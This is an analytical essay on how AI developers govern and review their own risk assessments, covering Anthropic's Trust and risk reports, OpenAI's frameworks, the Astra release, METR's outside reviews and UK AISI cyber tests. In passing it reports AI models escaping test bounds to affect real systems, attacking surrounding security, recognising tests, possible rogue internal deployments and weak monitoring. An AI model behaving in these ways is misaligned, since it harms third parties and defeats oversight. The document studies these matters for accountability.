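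OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. A company could easily combine public acknowledgement, which lets outsiders object, with Anthropic's rule, which brings in more decision-makers before the company acts.

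### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Trust gained the power on 29 April 2026 to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

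The power to request a review matters because Anthropic itself must commission a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

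This rule exists because outsiders can criticise a full report without an invitation. Anthropic also discloses where it has redacted text. But readers can't see what the drafters never included, so even a report with no redactions could omit the most worrying evidence.

The threshold has become harder to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1, the securities filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not because of what it had observed in current models. This finding is about the company's overall pace, so it doesn't establish which individual models now count as highly capable under the outside-review rule. The policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

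The Trust's new powers have limits too. A review it requests may be private, so the public might never learn the result. The trustees also depend heavily on Anthropic's briefings to know when a review is worth requesting. They have a say in who examines a report but, unless the report relies on competitors' risks, not in whether the company proceeds. The board can remove these powers by changing the policy after consulting the Trust, even without its consent, although directors might hesitate to offend a body that elects some of them.

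The timing also weakens the reviews. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on a draft, and it hopes eventually to complete the full outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report. That would be a considerable improvement, since comments made before the decision can still affect it.

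### Claude reviews the August report

Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. The company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment.

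This is a sensible use of a model. It can compare a long report with a large store of messages much faster than a human team could. If it finds a message that contradicts the report, a person can check the message, so the finding is useful even if nobody trusts the model.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. The reviewer was a Claude model, like those in the report, and Anthropic had trained it, chosen its question and controlled its access. A training fault that led Claude models to conceal evidence of misbehaviour could affect both the reviewer and the models under review. For such faults, the correlation r in the earlier formula might be close to 1, in which case a second review by Claude would add almost nothing.

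Anthropic raised its risk rating in the August report to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised by how much alarming information the company had volunteered. He came away slightly more positive about Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

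That presumption is hard to avoid with any self-review. A company that discloses ten mistakes looks more honest than one that discloses none, and probably is, but readers can't tell how many others it left out.

### OpenAI: advisers without a veto

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a danger threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or attacks on the model by human experts.

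If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment, or ask for more evidence.

The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" (the framework's term).

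This arrangement makes one identifiable person accountable for the decision, and a deadlocked committee can't hold up an urgent safety fix. But the executive whose plans the committee reviews also chooses its members, and the framework doesn't bar heads of research or product from joining. A member who objects to a launch may be objecting to a colleague's work in front of the executive who will decide whether to reappoint them.

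OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the internal safety review group's recommendations, except for highly sensitive material. This makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group without anyone in the company noticing. The public has no equivalent right. OpenAI promises to explain its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to disclose what the group recommended.

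### OpenAI's rules at each stage

During training, the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release them. These models could create a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For models at the lower "High" level, OpenAI requires security controls during development but can leave most other safeguards until deployment.

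In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents eventually to become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it was still working on a framework for them. If OpenAI adopts such a rule, reviewers will have a fixed point during training at which to object. Neither company's main policy now provides one for every large run.

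The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model with High cyber capability also needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Public release goes through the full sequence of reports and recommendations.

OpenAI described its technical safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. During external deployment, it also has to protect against misuse. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reported that, for research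 work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

These controls give people valuable time to exercise judgement, but a 35-second stop helps only if someone notices the problem and has the authority to give the instruction. The Preparedness Framework, rather than the list of controls, determines who has authority over deployment.

OpenAI wrote a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It mainly covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from the models evading oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in Europe, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't identify the subsidiary's directors or say how independent they are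 of the parent company.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, calls this second framework a watered-down version of the first. The criticism is reasonable for internal models, because violating the second framework can bring penalties under SB 53, while the broader promises about internal use are in the first, which is voluntary.

The criticism goes too far in other respects. The newer framework applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers manipulation of the public, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised outside testing only for deployments that it thought warranted the extra scrutiny, and only when suitable testers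 were available.

### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI applied its rules to a difficult case when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for Critical models. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified a standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

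On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into another AI company's systems.

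On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the largest of the training runs it had paused after that incident. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's own tests supported its decision. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

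These are large improvements, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product to make them. But within a few weeks, the company was designing the safeguards, deciding what would count as sufficient and judging whether Astra met that standard. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had still not updated the framework. The framework had no Critical standard that a reviewer could cite if they thought the safeguards were too weak.

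*Path to Astra* also doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board, so readers can't tell what the group recommended, whether anyone dissented, or whether the chief executive accepted the advice. OpenAI can stop a release, since Reuters reported that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month after safety tests. It is less clear how much the formal process contributed to that decision.

### The Safety and Security Committee

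The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive comes from an agreement with California and Delaware. In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the two states' attorneys general secured 20 concessions before allowing the change.

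On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how the corporation handles safety in development and deployment, and can require extra safeguards or halt a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for more information had delayed models at other times. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Testimony about past events is much better evidence of practice than a policy is, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public knows little about which models it delayed or why.

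The committee's independence is less impressive than its powers. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second such director within a year of the restructuring but had not yet done so. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a significant OpenAI customer.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. OpenAI may have provided staff without announcing it, and could disclose whether it did in the annual report that the agreements require. If the committee has no dedicated staff, it depends on management to tell it which problems deserve attention. It is also unclear how much the committee knew about the earlier security failures that led to the July incident.

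Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than the members of OpenAI's committee are, but they can usually only request a review. OpenAI's committee can stop a model's release, but almost all of its members also govern the business that would sell the model.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of these arrangements is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey. Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert weighted as they saw fit. The institute published the average grades but kept individual experts' grades confidential.

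Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and assess the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely within the company. It also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approached. It found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

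The governance grade doesn't measure reviewers' independence well. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. In other areas, the Index assesses risk governance and independent review of safety tests, but combines them with quite different matters. A company could therefore earn a respectable governance grade for protecting whistleblowers while letting its product chief approve every safety review.

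Some of the criteria also reflect the institute's own priorities. A company's score for information sharing depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Because much of the evidence comes from published policies, companies may get higher grades for describing their process well. The grades don't reflect Anthropic's August risk report, OpenAI's July incident or the release of Astra, which all came after the Index's cut-off date.

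### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" triggers a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's framework, which calls for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" a Google compliance council. This wording lets the company choose the council, perhaps a different one each time. Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover internal deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's panel still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

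The panel considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. An engineer who fears a lawsuit is less likely to challenge a safety assessment in public. At xAI, the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Even an excellent test would be of limited use there, because nobody would have to act on the result.

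Microsoft is not in the Index, but by signing the EU Code it promised to allocate responsibility for any of its models that pose systemic risk.

In the table, "not specified" means the company's main safety policy doesn't settle the point. A dash means the Index's summary has no finding on the point, although the company may have published an answer elsewhere. The entries on outside review include the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

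| Company | Reporting line and final decision | Separation of builders from reviewers | Board role | Outside review | Index governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Experts send their assessment to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide; the experts' own managers are not specified | Internal criticism required; critics' independence not specified | Usually learns of the decision afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the Trust asks; yearly check of procedure | B |
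| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides | Group consists of company leaders; independence from research and product not specified | Board can reverse decisions; the nonprofit's committee can halt releases | Largely at OpenAI's discretion; pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | C |
| Google DeepMind | One or more councils approve response plans; unclear who could halt deployment against executives' wishes | – | – | Signed the EU Code through Google; panel recommended an independent audit | C− |
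| Meta | – | – | – | Refused to sign the EU Code; panel recommended a way to audit its framework | D+ |
| xAI | No procedure linking thresholds to deployment decisions | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | – | Signed the EU Code's safety chapter | F |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Signed the EU Code | Not graded |

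## Company risk assessments compared with outside reviews of them

A company's written rules show how it intends to judge risk. Comparing its risk assessments with an outsider's assessments of the same models is a more direct test of how well it does so. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way five times, in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026.

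In each review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but found problems with the reasons its report gave for it. Those problems matter even when the conclusion is right. A weak argument can lead to the right conclusion while models are too limited to do much harm, and the company may well use the same argument for more capable models.

Neither METR's agreement nor the absence of a catastrophe proves that Anthropic was right. If both organizations put the yearly risk at one in a thousand and the true figure was one in fifty, a year without a catastrophe would still be 98% likely.

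### October 2025: the pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations that its own policy might later impose. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative, such as secretly spoiling safety research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the claim applied to internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and to future models within a specified range.

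METR received drafts with and without redactions, along with other internal material, so it could check whether the redacted passages changed the argument. METR and Anthropic each revised their documents during the review. Both METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, accepted the risk level but not all of the argument and evidence.

Two employees publicly criticised their employer's report, which is encouraging for self-review. But the internal and outside reviewers worked from similar material supplied by Anthropic, so they could easily have missed the same things. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have worked against a developer who tried to game the review.

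### March 2026: two versions of one report

The next report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March, with an account of the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and promised another review if the final text included changes that affected its opinion.

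METR again saw the unredacted report for its review of the February version, including five passages that the public could not read (METR, 2026). It also had its own earlier estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon and preliminary results from several tests it had not released. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Because METR collected this evidence separately, Anthropic could not select or edit it, so the review depended less on the company than a careful reading of the report alone would have.

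METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it wanted deeper analysis. One of its concerns was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This can make the results of an alignment assessment, which investigates whether a model acts as its developers intend, look better than they should. METR also thought some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

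Publishing the outside reviews of both the original and the revised risk report is good practice. If a company revises its report in response to an outsider's comments, the revised version reflects both organisations' work, so readers need the review of the original to judge how good the company's own assessment was.

### May 2026: sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the case rested on a survey of 16 staff members about their use of the model.

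METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and the framing of its questions may have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

The miscount makes little numerical difference. If all 15 people who answered a question said no, and they were a random sample of the staff, the share of all staff who would have said yes could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. With 16 answers, the limit would be 17%. But a second person with the raw data should catch this kind of mistake before publication, and somebody at Anthropic had reviewed this section, since METR saw a draft of that internal review.

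Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate AI research long before that, and that this acceleration could add to the same danger. This gap in the argument, which a larger survey with the same questions would not have fixed, was more serious than the gap in the data.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. METR recommended larger, more finely graded surveys and other measurements that would give earlier warning.

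### October 2026: agreement for a different reason

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

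METR had much less material for this review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

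The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

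This kind of agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a model is harmless due to its limited abilities, the next model may not be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness might be more common. Acknowledging such limitations makes a report more useful, but it doesn't settle how much confidence the remaining evidence deserves.

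Anthropic had also helped word an earlier METR text. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release in September. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the text that appeared in the system card. The assessment drew mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, half the time that the EU Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

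### November 2026: the factor of two

The sharpest disagreement was about a threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that accelerates AI research. If models greatly speed up work on their successors, people have less time to find problems with one generation before the next arrives. The threshold is meant as an early warning and applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

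In August, Anthropic rated this risk as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less sure than in its previous report because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show which were more capable. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the report also had a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative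 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company did think a figure below two was more likely. But the public report would have led readers to think the models were safely below the threshold, when the private report showed they were close to it. The many employees who receive the unredacted assessment could presumably have noticed this difference too, but it became public because an outsider had both versions.

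In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, from her reading of the evidence and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

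Anthropic must commission a full outside review only for reports on models beyond this threshold. When the company judged in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, it was therefore also judging whether it had to commission such a review. The public still got an outside opinion, because METR had started work at Anthropic two days before the report came out.

### How METR measured the acceleration

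METR did its review alongside a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

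Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

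The public part of the evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives these results for Anthropic's version of the index since October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
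| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the overall uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index underestimated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Access to internal data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in progress more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that someone with access only to the public models could argue for a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

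AI's share of the acceleration is harder to determine. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

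Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument concerns computing power for experiments, which METR's point about training compute doesn't fully address. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power to test their ideas, and some of the resulting progress is due to the computers. Tadepalli uses a model in which

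progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If compute stayed fixed, labour would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 to double progress. Labour growth includes hiring, so AI's share of the gain would be smaller than labour's.

A threshold for the overall speed of progress could give a different result from a threshold for AI's contribution, even if everyone agreed on the data. Suppose the overall rate of progress has doubled. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. If AI caused less than half, it raised the rate to less than 1.5 times the old one.

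### What Anthropic removed

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

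The redactions have a serious purpose, because details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help rivals do the same, which could make the whole industry more dangerous. But withholding those details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge how much of the removed text needed protection.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR itself said they must rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the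 analysis of the bottlenecks.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

In the October review, Anthropic had the power to veto the whole text but removed nothing, and the reviewers had seen only the internal report. In November, METR had far more access, and far more of its evidence was redacted. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an outside review, since a company has nothing to redact if the reviewers saw nothing sensitive.

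News coverage also left out much of the detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for progress on well-specified tasks and used a longer baseline period.

### The statement of 10 November

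Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it had met the threshold because of its overall pace and the models it expected.

This brought Anthropic closer to METR, but Anthropic did not concede that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the line, as METR thought. It relied instead on what it expected from later models. Both could be right, since either ground is enough under the policy. If METR's suspicion was correct, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late, and its models may have kept getting better at speeding up research in that time.

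It isn't clear how much METR's review contributed to the change. Anthropic had new data by November and may have been about to reach the same conclusion. It also made the statement in a securities filing, where a company can face liability for misleading investors, so its lawyers had reason to be cautious regardless of METR's review.

### Five agreements

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | Did the report support it? |
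|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Partly; doubts about some of the argument and evidence |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Yes | Partly; more analysis needed, especially of evaluation awareness |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Yes, because of later evidence | No |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Yes, as a best guess and mainly because capabilities were limited | Not enough for confidence |
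| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, with AI's acceleration below a factor of two | Yes on the risk; the models had plausibly crossed the threshold | It understated the acceleration |

Five agreements out of five is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR rejected 30% of a company's conclusions in the long run, and the reviews were independent of each other, it would still agree with five in a row about one time in six. These five reviews were also far from independent, because the same two organisations were considering similar arguments about successive versions of the same models.

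METR also never concluded that the risk was high, so these reviews can't show whether Anthropic would recognise and report a high risk. They do show that its reports can overstate the strength of the evidence, as the February 2026 risk report did, and understate how close a model is to a threshold, as the August report did. Both errors favour the company, but Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating in August out of caution.

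### The UK institute reads the same transcripts

Two further comparisons involve the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In both, the institute ran its own tests, whereas METR mostly reviewed arguments and records that Anthropic had produced.

The first began with an evaluation in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic and the institute each published a further analysis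 on 23 October.

They had read the same transcripts but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause is hard to identify because several explanations fit the result. Training may have made the newer models more careful about limits, or they may be better at recognising a test. The newer models may also have had fewer opportunities to misbehave, because the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training has made the models more careful, but it may not if they have only learned to recognise tests.

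Access to the transcripts can't resolve a disagreement of this kind, since both sides had them. Resolving it would take new experiments, such as running old and new models in the same environment while varying how much it looks like a test. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had designed the test, so each had some reason to look for causes outside its own work. Publishing both analyses on the same day was a good way to handle this, because readers could see where the two differed.

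In the second comparison, the institute said its test result supported OpenAI's rating. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" cyber rating on 1 September 2026, and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

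The test was imperfect because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, so the result strongly supports a judgement that OpenAI had first reached from its own tests.

In this case, OpenAI gave its model the worst rating available, and an outside institute confirmed the rating three months after OpenAI released the first of the two models. This is good evidence that an integrated company can recognise a dangerous capability in a product it is about to sell. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results don't show whether OpenAI was right to judge those safeguards sufficient for release.

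### Four companies at once

METR has also done one assessment that covers several companies and does not start from a company's own report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May.

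The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought. They also shared non-public information, including how staff used the models. METR examined whether agents had the means to cause harm inside the company, whether they might have a motive, and whether the company's controls left them an opportunity.

METR's main result, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This means such a deployment was possible, not that METR had seen one. METR also found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring.

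According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a METR thread reposted by backlist, METR gave each company a private report on its own models, and the company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR would publish. Seeing the findings before deciding what to release may have encouraged the companies to share more, but it also gave them some control over how much of the evidence against them the public could read. METR stated that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in cases marked in the report. This is much better than in November, when redactions covered most of the key evidence.

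A shared assessment also makes it harder for one company to set the terms. METR could ask all four companies for the same kinds of evidence, and it would notice if one refused, even if the public did not. A shared assessment can also reveal a weakness common to the companies, which each company's own reviewers might accept as normal industry practice.

But all four companies chose to take part, just as Anthropic chose to share its risk reports with METR. Companies that expect to do badly have more reason not to participate, and the public learns least about them. xAI was not among the four, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

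## Incidents that tested in-house review

An incident tests whether staff notice a problem as it develops and tell someone who can and will stop it, whereas a risk report shows how a company reasons when its staff have weeks to write. Most of the evidence in the AI cases below comes from the companies' own accounts, supplemented by leaked emails, press reports or an invited investigator. The last case, Boeing's 737 MAX, is older and much better documented because official inquiries could demand internal records.

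### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

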